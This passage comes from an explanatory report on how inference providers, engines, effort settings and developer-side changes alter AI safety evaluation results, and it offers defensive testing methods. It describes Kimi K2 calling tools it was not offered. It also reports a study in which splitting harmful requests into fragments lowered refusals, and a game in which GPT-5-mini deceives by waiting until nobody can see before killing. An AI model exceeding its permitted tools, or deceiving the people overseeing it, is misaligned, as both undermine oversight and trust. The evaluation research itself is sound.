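- The parser expected tool-call labels in one exact format. When the model used a slightly different label, the parser discarded the whole call.

After Moonshot fixed the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 were still invalid. The contributor found that in some of these, the model had called tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but weren't offered in the current request. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that prevents this by blocking the tokens for any tool not offered, and vLLM had no equivalent.

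So a developer's own endpoint doesn't always show the model's unaltered behavior. K2 tends to try to call tools it hasn't been given, and Moonshot's software hides this. A test of whether agents stay within their permissions would find violations through vLLM and none through Moonshot. Both results would be accurate, because the vLLM test measures the model and the Moonshot test measures Moonshot's product.

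Together, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volc had valid-call rates of 72–73% for K2 0905, close to those of the standard engines vLLM (76%) and SGLang (73%). This suggests that these companies also ran K2 without such a component. Moonshot has advised providers to add one. It also now works with the engines' developers and gives providers early access to new models, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced a broader set of checks alongside Kimi K2.6.

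### Settings, limits, precision and filters

Customers cause some of the differences. Moonshot traced a significant share of the odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings. Its API now forces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. This prevents mistakes, but evaluators can't test the model at temperature zero through Moonshot.

Some endpoints reduce how much the model can read or write. Epoch AI found three providers that cut replies off before the advertised limit, and others that returned empty or incomplete replies before reaching any limit. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens, which some providers don't allow. Epoch AI also found that providers were noticeably worse at serving a new model, GLM-4.6, than an established one, which is awkward for evaluators who want to test models as soon as they come out.

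Quantization is harder to judge from the outside. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in a 4-bit format, so a "4-bit" label on an endpoint for this model doesn't imply any loss. A label also wouldn't have revealed Azure's fault, which was unrelated to precision.

Of these causes, filters affect refusals most directly but have the least evidence behind them. If one provider blocks harmful requests before they reach the model and another doesn't, their refusal rates will differ even if everything else is identical. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss warns that some companies will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists "safety wrappers" among the ways endpoints for one model can differ, but it measures price, speed, context length and compatibility rather than filtering.

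### Five serving engines on the same hardware

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested how much the engine alone can change a model's results. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on five engines and compared the results with those from Transformers, a standard software library. They kept the weights, precision, prompts and graphics chip the same and set the temperature to zero. They also processed one request at a time, which rules out batching as a cause.

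The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model called DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. It scored 78.5% on GSM8K with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine popular for running models on personal computers. It scored 73.5% with LMDeploy, and its scores with the other three engines were within 0.3 points of its Transformers score. Qwen3 4B's scores varied by only 0.4 points across all the engines.

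Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the large gap. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, even though the researchers had configured it to leave the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is a poor setting for maths because solutions have to repeat the same numbers. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. These gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects must overlap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same corrections raised the score by 8.3 and 1.7 points, which together almost exactly match its 9.9-point gap.

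Smaller differences remained after these corrections. Prefix caching, in which the engine reuses its calculations for text it has already processed, changed one model's GPQA score by 3.5 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores, so there is no correct engine to recommend, but evaluators can at least use the same one throughout a comparison.

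Commercial providers often use customised engines that Pape and colleagues couldn't test. Their study shows that the engine can cause gaps as large as most of those in the first gpt-oss comparison, but not that the engine caused the gaps in that comparison.

### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

Artificial Analysis turned its one-off comparison into a regular measurement in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* describes three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents. The company runs each test several times on every endpoint and on its own copy of the model, which it sets up as the developer recommends. If sⱼ is the endpoint's score on test j and rⱼ the score of the company's own copy, then

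index = 100 · (1/3) Σⱼ (sⱼ / rⱼ)

In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), a score of 100 means that an endpoint matches the reference copy. 24 of 103 endpoints, covering six models, scored significantly below 100. If every endpoint matched the reference, only two or three would fall below a 95% interval by chance.

The average margin of error is 4.3 points, so the index can miss a fault that affects only one test. An endpoint that lost 12% of its tool-calling score and nothing else would have an index of 96, which is within that margin. Readers therefore also need the three separate scores.

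The index runs each endpoint at the maximum reply length and reasoning effort it supports, so a low limit counts against the endpoint. These limits seem to matter a lot. When the index launched, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the lowest-scoring endpoints for two models wrote about half as many tokens as the reference copy.

For gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists unlabelled percentages that appear to be index scores:

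| Endpoint | Apparent index | Price per million tokens | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 101% | Not among the cheapest five | 105 |
| CoreWeave | 98% | $0.04 (cheapest) | 33 |
| DeepInfra | 97% | $0.05 | 45 |
| DeepInfra Turbo | 84% | Not among the cheapest five | 180 |
| Google Vertex | 72% | $0.12 | 423 |
| Cloudflare | 70% | $0.39 (most expensive) | 118 |

Amazon went from one of the lowest scores in August 2025 to the highest, so an old comparison is a poor guide to an endpoint's current quality. Cloudflare's low score may partly reflect its context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. The long-document questions contain about 100,000 tokens of input, so Cloudflare's limit of 116,000 would leave about 16,000 for reasoning and the answer, compared with about 31,000 on most other endpoints.

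### Equal accuracy and unequal refusals

The AIME comparison, Moonshot's verifier and the three tests in the index do not measure refusal or deception. An evaluator might still hope that an endpoint with normal accuracy also refuses normally.

The evidence suggests that a large change in accuracy between inference engines isn't a reliable sign of a change in safety. Pape and colleagues ran JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, on two of their models whose accuracy varied widely between engines. The attack success rate for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B varied by 8.9 points. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently on every engine, even though its maths score varied by 10.2 points. The researchers traced the causes of the variation only on maths and science questions, so it's unclear whether Ollama's defaults also affected the jailbreak results.

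The often-quoted gap of 10 points or more in security tests of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, comes from ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, which compared two setups rather than two companies. One was a consumer graphics card running Transformers, and the other was a data-centre chip running vLLM. Both the hardware and the engine differed, so the test can't show which one caused the gap. The engine is more likely, because Pape and colleagues found that the gaps between engines stayed about the same on a different chip. ndurner also saw inconsistencies through OpenRouter in pilot tests, but gives no figures.

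Many answers can also change without an equally large change in the accuracy score. Running the DeepSeek model in Ollama instead of Transformers changed its answers to 27.4% of the maths questions but lowered its score by only 16.6 points. The experiments with quantized models found the same pattern in refusals, and in some formats the changes didn't cancel out.

A low capability score is thus a good reason to reject an endpoint, but a normal score isn't enough to accept it for a refusal test. The evaluator also has to send the same harmful requests to the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, then compare the refusals. Testing for deception would require comparing them on deception scenarios, since neither maths scores nor refusals would reveal a change in deceptive behaviour.

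### Model Equality Testing

Two other methods compare the text itself and don't need a grader. In Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues developed, the evaluator asks whether an API's replies could have come from the released weights. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe it as a comparison of two samples. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the released weights on trusted hardware and collect several replies to each of a set of prompts.
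2. Collect replies to the same prompts from the API, with the same sampling settings.
3. Measure how similar the replies are within each sample and between the two.
4. Check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, for example by shuffling the replies between the samples many times and recalculating it.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy. If y and y′ are two replies from the weights, z and z′ two from the API, and k a function that scores the similarity of two texts, then

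MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

where E is the average over random pairs. Gao and colleagues compare texts position by position and look for matching characters or tokens.

As a simpler example, let k be 1 if two replies open with the same word and 0 otherwise. Suppose replies from the weights open with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30%, while replies from the API open with each word half the time. Two replies from the weights then match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the API with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The result is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

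The test detected a typical distortion, such as quantization, 77% of the time with about ten replies per prompt. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights.

The method works on any API that returns text, even if the engine behind it is unknown. But it doesn't identify what caused a difference or whether the difference matters for safety. A pass is only moderate evidence, since the test misses a typical distortion about a quarter of the time. The result also applies only to the prompts in the sample. Coding questions wouldn't trigger a provider's filter, for example, so an evaluator who cares about refusals should include harmful requests.

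### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues use a stricter method, Token-DiFR, which checks each returned token against the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. Most engines sample a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. The check is possible because the noise comes from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it.

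The evaluator feeds the prompt and the provider's reply into the trusted copy, which calculates the logits at every position in one pass. Because the trusted copy reads the provider's own text, an early difference doesn't throw off the rest of the comparison. At each position, the score is

δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

where ℓ is the logit, g the noise and T the temperature, v is the token that the trusted copy would choose and p the one that the provider returned. If they are the same token, δ is zero.

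Take the three possible openings to the phishing request from earlier, at a temperature of 1 and with made-up noise:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry" | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| "Dear" | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The trusted copy picks "Sorry". Suppose quantization has changed the provider's logits to 1.8 for "Sorry" and 1.15 for "Sure". Their totals become 1.9 and 1.95, so the provider returns "Sure", and δ is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. One mismatch is weak evidence of a problem, because ordinary rounding can also change which token is picked when the totals are close. The evaluator therefore averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from setups known to be sound.

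In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider's setup was correct. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from correct ones almost perfectly, scoring a random 4-bit batch higher than a random correct one more than 99.9% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The same change was harder to detect in Qwen3-30B when the correct setups included two types of GPU, because the GPUs themselves caused some of the mismatches.

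The main obstacle is the seed. Epoch AI notes that not all providers let customers set it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by sending requests at temperature zero, where the noise drops out of the formula. They tried this in a small case study of companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. But at temperature zero, the method can't check whether a provider applies other temperatures or top-p correctly. It also wouldn't work on Moonshot's own endpoint in thinking mode, where the temperature is always 1.0.

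Like Model Equality Testing, Token-DiFR requires a trusted copy of the weights, so neither method can check a closed model from the outside. An evaluator who has a trusted copy could also run the whole safety test on it.

### Running the model on one's own hardware

Self-hosting gives the evaluator control over the engine, its version, the precision and the template, while pinning a provider gives neither that control nor a guarantee of stable answers. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, had eight models classify sentences from British election manifestos through OpenRouter, 100 times per sentence. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers, so pinning would have removed less than half of it. On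 the researchers' own hardware, the labels were fully reproducible at temperature zero.

That holds only while the setup stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the batch size or the number or type of GPUs can change a model's answers.

Reproducible results can still be wrong. An evaluator who installed vLLM and K2 before the repairs would have repeatedly got less than a fifth of the valid tool calls that Moonshot's API produced. Self-hosted models therefore need the same check against the developer's published scores as any other endpoint. OpenAI provides a compatibility test for gpt-oss that evaluators can run on their own copy.

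The cost depends mostly on the size of the model and how many requests the evaluator runs at once. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single H100, a common data-centre chip (Artificial Analysis, 2025). If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, it would have to generate about 4,100 tokens per second to match the cheapest providers, which charge $0.17 per million output tokens. At 100 tokens per second, a plausible speed for one request at a time, a million tokens would cost about $7.

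Either price is affordable for a safety test of ordinary size. Ten replies to each of 400 requests, at 2,000 tokens per reply, come to 8 million tokens. That would cost about $1.40 through the cheapest providers, or $56 and 22 hours on the rented chip at the slow speed. Larger models need more hardware. Artificial Analysis used eight chips for its reference copy of Kimi K3 and 16 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, or 240 chip-hours, not counting any safety test.

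A team that can't afford to host a large model for a whole study could rent the hardware for a few hours, collect reference replies to a sample of its test requests, and use them to choose an endpoint. It could then run the full test through that endpoint, resending the sample at the start and end of the run to detect any changes the provider makes in between.

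## Safety tests at different levels of reasoning effort

An evaluator who runs a model on trusted hardware still has to choose a level of reasoning effort. In one test with harmful requests, moving gpt-oss-120b from low to high effort raised its share of safe replies from 12% to 63%.

### What an evaluator can set

Anthropic's models have up to five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so the amount of reasoning at one level varies from request to request. The response limit is the only hard cap.

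The effort setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls, and Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early in long agent tasks. An agent that takes fewer harmful actions at low effort may therefore just be taking fewer actions of every kind.

Claude also decides for each request whether to reason, and no effort level guarantees that it will. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude can skip reasoning when it only has to process a tool's output, even at max effort, and that it tends to reason less as a conversation gets longer. If an agent does something harmful late in a long task, it may have reasoned very little first, whatever effort level the evaluator chose.

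Anthropic suggests adding "Think carefully before responding" to the system prompt to get more reasoning, so a safety prompt with similar wording could change both the model's instructions and how much it reasons.

To measure the effect of reasoning, the evaluator has to send the same requests at different levels of reasoning effort. Comparing the replies where Claude reasoned with those where it didn't would be misleading, because Claude reasons more on difficult requests and the two groups therefore contain different requests.

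Turning reasoning off completely isn't always possible, and Opus 5.5 rejects requests to do so. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning* says that setting the thinking budget to "none" in Docker's agent software disables reasoning in OpenAI's models only from GPT-5.6 onwards. Older reasoning models still produce hidden reasoning tokens at that setting, so an evaluator could easily mistakenly report such a run as a test without reasoning.

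Anthropic also returns only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, though it reports how many tokens the full reasoning took. Evaluators can therefore measure the reasoning's length, but they can search for deceptive plans only in the summary, if there is one.

### One label, different amounts of reasoning

A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs at high on Opus 5 and at medium on Opus 5.5. An evaluator who reruns an old script on the newer model without setting the level would change both the model and the effort, and might attribute the whole difference in results to the weights. Setting the level explicitly doesn't fully solve this, because the same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic says this is true of Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and advises customers to test all the levels again.

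Descriptions of "high" also differ:

| Documentation | What Claude does at "high" |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, an earlier version | "Almost always thinks" |
| Anthropic's current version | Thinks on most requests that benefit from it |
| AWS's *Adaptive thinking* | "Always thinks" |

The table shows that a reader can't tell from the label how much reasoning a model does. It doesn't prove that "high" now means less reasoning, because a company can reword its documentation without changing its models. An AWS page that covers Opus 5.5 gives "high" as the default, but Anthropic's default for that model is "medium". Either the AWS page is out of date or the default depends on where the customer buys access.

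### Harmful requests spread through a long text

The 12% and 63% come from Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026). *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* split each of 100 harmful requests into fragments, none of which stated the whole request. The model received the fragments, either alone or scattered through old books, and was asked to describe the complete procedure. To refuse, it had to infer the whole request from the fragments and recognise that the request was harmful.

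For gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe replies was:

| Added text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Each figure is an average over 300 replies, covering three ways of splitting the requests. The standard error for 72% is about 2.6 points, so the rise from low to medium effort is far too large to be noise, while the difference between 91% and 92% is within the noise. With the long text, going from medium to high effort still added 23 points. An evaluator who tested only the short text would have concluded that raising effort above medium makes no difference.

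(The paper also gives an average across all text lengths of 27.0% for low effort. That doesn't fit the other figures. Even if no reply had been safe at the third length, 16,000 tokens, the average would have been 28%.)

The effort level could also have changed the paper's ranking of 15 models. In the main comparison, gpt-oss-120b ranks ninth, averaging 40% on split requests in the longest texts, the same as its score at medium effort. If the other models' scores stayed the same, it would rank third at high effort and 14th at low.

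A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fulfilling the harmful request, counted as unsafe. Vague or incomplete replies therefore counted as safe, and blank replies caused by truncation would too. Higher effort makes truncation more likely, so an evaluator would have to check the truncation rate before attributing the whole gain in safety to better judgment.

The reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggests that at least some of the gain is real. With 16,000 tokens of added text, the share of its replies that were safe rose from 7% at low effort to 76% at high effort, while the average length of its reasoning grew from 311 to 3,884 characters. The share of unsafe replies in which the model had failed to recognise the harm fell from 78% to 57%. This is a correlation, and Fu and colleagues don't claim that better recognition explains the whole gain.

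### Why a deceiver won less often

More reasoning effort seems to have made GPT-5-mini less successful at deception in a version of the game Among Us. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built this version in Minecraft with eight AI players. Two imposters try to kill the six crewmates without being identified. The crewmates win if they complete their tasks or vote out both imposters. The imposters win if they kill enough crewmates or if the game reaches its limit, which is 200 steps by default.

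GPT-5-mini played the imposters in two games against each of 12 models at each effort setting. It won 14 of 24 games (58%) at the original setting and five of 24 (21%) at high effort. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Changing the scaffold's memory and planning had a smaller effect, with GPT-5-mini's win rate ranging from 46% to 67% across the four combinations tested at the original effort setting.

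The model's plans suggest this happened because, at high effort, it kept putting off kills until nobody could see, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks. Only two of its five wins involved a successful kill, and the other three came when the game ran out of time.

The model was still trying to deceive, but it acted too slowly to win, so this isn't evidence that it had become less willing to deceive. Waiting until there were no witnesses was a way to hide what it was doing, and an independent annotator listed this kind of patience among the imposters' deceptive behaviors in a sample of other games from the study.

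Win rate also depends on moving around the map, choosing targets and timing, so it is a poor measure of honesty. Across the 12 models at their usual settings, Ahn and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.16) between win rate as an imposter and score on an honesty benchmark, and it could easily be due to chance. The game also assigns the model the role of deceiver, so it doesn't test whether the model is willing to deceive. To test that, researchers would have to let the model choose between an honest and a dishonest way to reach its goal, then count how often it chose the dishonest one at each effort level.

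The result complicates the usual advice for capability tests, which is to give the model the best conditions available. An evaluator who assumed that high effort was best would have measured a 21% win rate and missed the 58%. The researchers call the experiment exploratory, and it covers only one model in one game, but it is a good reason to test more than one effort level.

### No uniform effect across eight models

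*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning effort on many more models, but did not test refusal or deception. Its 285 questions describe a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged. In one, an e-book reader falls into five centimetres of water where a healthy Labrador is standing, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Four human raters always chose the object. The study measures how often models put the person or animal first, but does not treat the raters' choice as the morally correct answer.

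| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% | 2.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% | 7.5% |

The rate fell in seven of the eight models, but the size and shape of the effect varied a lot. For GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the drop came between "none" and "low", where the rate fell from 31.1% to 6.4%. For MiniMax M3, the rate rose slightly between "disabled" and "low", and the whole drop came at the next setting. Any difference between these two models at "low" would therefore mostly reflect what that label means for each model.

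The effect of reasoning can even reverse within one model. Li and colleagues chose eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first, and asked about the two risks separately before asking for a decision. Among conversations in which Qwen3.5-27B ranked the risks correctly, it still put the person or animal first 22.6% of the time without reasoning and 57.8% with it, whereas reasoning had lowered the rate on the full benchmark. The smaller test used both selected scenes and extra questions, so it's unclear which caused the reversal. Three other models also had higher rates at higher effort in this test, but by only one or two conversations each.

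### Refusals settled at the start of reasoning

The results on split requests suggest that reasoning helps models notice harm, but *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this happens often. The study tested four open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and three with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones.

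They recorded the model's internal state at the first reasoning token of each reply and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one reply that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the classifier gave the refusal the higher score 84–95% of the time, depending on the model. The first token itself was almost useless for prediction, so the classifier was using other information in the internal state.

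The researchers also cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, they measured disagreement as

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. If every case were alike, that would mean about 19 answers in 20 agreed. But the same average could come from a mixture in which four cases in five were completely settled and the fifth was a coin flip, so a sizeable minority of requests may still have been open.

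A further test examined points where the reasoning text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Between 71% and 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer. A switch in the text therefore may not mean that the model's decision has changed.

Turning reasoning on changed the majority decision for at most 30% of prompts. Three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b refused both more often. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

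### Do the results conflict?

Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b, so a difference in models does not fully explain their disagreement. More reasoning effort raised the share of safe replies from 7% to 76% in one study, but reasoning did not change most decisions in the other.

Differences between the requests probably explain much of this. Ri and colleagues used prompts that contained the whole request, although many disguised it with a jailbreak. A model can often recognise such a request while reading it. When a request is split into fragments, the model may not be able to recognise it until it has put them together, which takes reasoning. Earlier work that Ri and colleagues cite found a similar pattern outside safety, where a model's early internal state can often be used to predict its answer to an easy question, but much less reliably for a hard one.

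Both results could also be true if changing the effort level shifts the model's decision about whether to refuse before it starts to reason, and the reasoning that follows rarely changes that decision. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt, and gpt-oss reads it from a line in the system message, so the model has already processed the setting when reasoning begins. Ri and colleagues found that the signal for refusal becomes strong near the end of the prompt. Their method of cutting off the reasoning partway doesn't test this explanation because the prompt stays the same.

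Running their classifier on split requests at each effort level would help separate these explanations. If it predicted refusals poorly at the first token, the later reasoning would be affecting whether the model refuses. If it predicted them well and its predictions changed with the effort level, the setting would be acting mostly like an instruction.

The other two studies don't contradict either result, because they measured different behaviors. Winning a game depends on how well a model deceives, and choosing between a dog and an e-book reader depends on how it weighs two harmless options. These findings don't predict whether more effort would make a model refuse more often.

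### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The models included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which always reason, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 could run with or without reasoning. OpenAI turned reasoning on for the Claude models by default and labeled the results without it "no thinking".

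This labelling mattered because it let readers compare one Claude model with itself. Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 to help with misuse, but o3 differs from them in both training and use of reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from reasoning. Turning reasoning on for both Claude and o3 doesn't make them equal either, since one may reason for longer than the other. Readers who want to know which product refuses more can still use such a comparison, as long as the settings match what customers get.

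### Choosing which levels to test

The simplest protection is an effort sweep, in which the evaluator sends the same requests at the lowest, default and highest effort levels and adds the levels in between if the results differ. With 400 requests and one reply to each at every level, a refusal rate near 70% has to change by about six percentage points to be distinguishable from random variation. Comparing the replies request by request can reveal smaller changes. The sweep should include some difficult cases, such as long contexts. When Fu and colleagues left each request in one piece, gpt-oss-120b gave safe replies at least 98% of the time in the main comparison, so more effort could hardly improve the result.

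For each level, the evaluator can report the average number of reasoning tokens, the share of replies with no reasoning tokens and the share that hit the response limit. Readers can use token counts to see when one model's "low" is close to another's "medium". The counts are only a rough measure of computation, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Forcing two models to use the same number of tokens would test them under conditions that few customers use.

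A comparison meant to guide customers should use each product's default effort level, set explicitly so that a later change to the default doesn't affect reruns. A misuse evaluation should separately report results for the level at which the model refuses least, because anyone who can set the level can choose that one, and an average across levels would hide the weakness. For gpt-oss-120b and split requests, that level was low.

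## Changes that developers make to their own served models

An evaluator who buys access from the company that trained a model avoids the problems with routers and outside providers. But the company can still change how it runs the model, by accident or on purpose, without changing the model's name.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their dates and causes:

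| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August (fix began 4 September) | 0.8% at first, 16% at worst |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Faulty token selection | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Not published |

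The routing bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for a longer context window. A routine change on 29 August made it much worse, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked two days later. Once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period got at least one degraded reply. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running Claude and other models, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

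The corruption bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English replies. Both this bug and the token-selection bug affected only Anthropic's own API.

The token-selection bug could matter most for refusals. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made the method drop the most likely one. In the phishing example, "Sorry" has a probability of 66.5% at a temperature of 1. If the software drops it, the probability of "Sure" rises from 24.5% to 73%, and no reply opens with a refusal. Anthropic didn't report whether the bug changed any refusals.

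Even at temperature zero, Anthropic's software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic discovered this in December 2024 and added a workaround. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault in the approximate method.

### Why the usual tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then releases it to a small group first, but none of this caught the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one bad token may not change the final answer. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Whether the token-selection bug appeared depended on the batch size, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

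An outside evaluator running a refusal test would have had little chance of noticing the routing bug. Suppose the wrong servers refused 50% of harmful requests instead of 70%. With 16% of requests misrouted, the measured rate would be 66.8%, which is 3.2 points too low but within the 4.5-point margin of error for 400 requests.

Agent tests were more exposed to misrouting, because a task takes many requests and a misrouted conversation tended to stay misrouted. The affected requests would have been concentrated in a few runs, so error bars that treat every request as independent would have been too narrow. The riskiest design was a comparison across dates, such as a baseline run in mid-August and a new condition run on 31 August.

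Researchers with Claude results from those weeks can compare their model, dates and access route with Anthropic's list, and rerun a sample if they match. The postmortem doesn't identify individual requests, so they can't tell which replies to remove. Checking for known problems at the time wouldn't have been enough, because Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs as resolved on 9 September and added only three days later that one of them also affected Opus 3.

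### The same API with a worse product

In spring 2026, users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model, none of which affected the API:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic told users about this, but most kept the new default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
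- From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. In later tests, this instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

The results of a safety test that used Claude Code as its scaffold could have changed for any of these reasons, while results from the same test run through the API did not. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, partly because many employees used a different build from the public one.

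One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, did measure a decline by analysing 6,852 of her Claude Code session files (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files straight away. The symptoms she described closely matched Anthropic's later explanation, though it didn't confirm everything she reported. She could measure the change because she had kept detailed records from before it.

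### Claude Fable's silent safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deliberately make a model perform worse on some requests. It had released the same weights as two products, Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public, with extra safeguards. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

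Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage from the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, by steering the model's internal state or by fine-tuning a small set of weights, in which case flagged requests would have run on slightly different weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The launch announcement listed the other safeguards but left this one out.

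After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and replaced the silent safeguard with a visible one. The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry for 11 June and describes only the new behavior, in which flagged requests are refused or sent to an Opus model. The model welfare section still refers to the old version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, though Anthropic says the launched version did not increase apparent distress.

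### How silent degradation lowers a capability score

A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic can still affect most of a specialised test. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks normally and 35% when the safeguard degrades it, and the flagged tasks are as hard as the rest. If an ordinary coding benchmark triggers the safeguard on 0.03% of its tasks, the model scores 59.99%. A test of building training systems for language models might trigger it on 80% of tasks, which would lower the score to 40%.

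The replies would still look cooperative, so the evaluator would probably conclude that the model wasn't very good at this work. The result would correctly describe what Fable 5's customers got but understate what the weights could do for Anthropic, or for someone who stole them. Anthropic avoided this problem in its own assessment of AI research ability by testing Mythos 5, but outside researchers with ordinary access had only Fable 5.

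### Reasons for secrecy and the case against it

Anthropic restricted this work because it could help other developers build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban mostly restrains companies willing to follow it.

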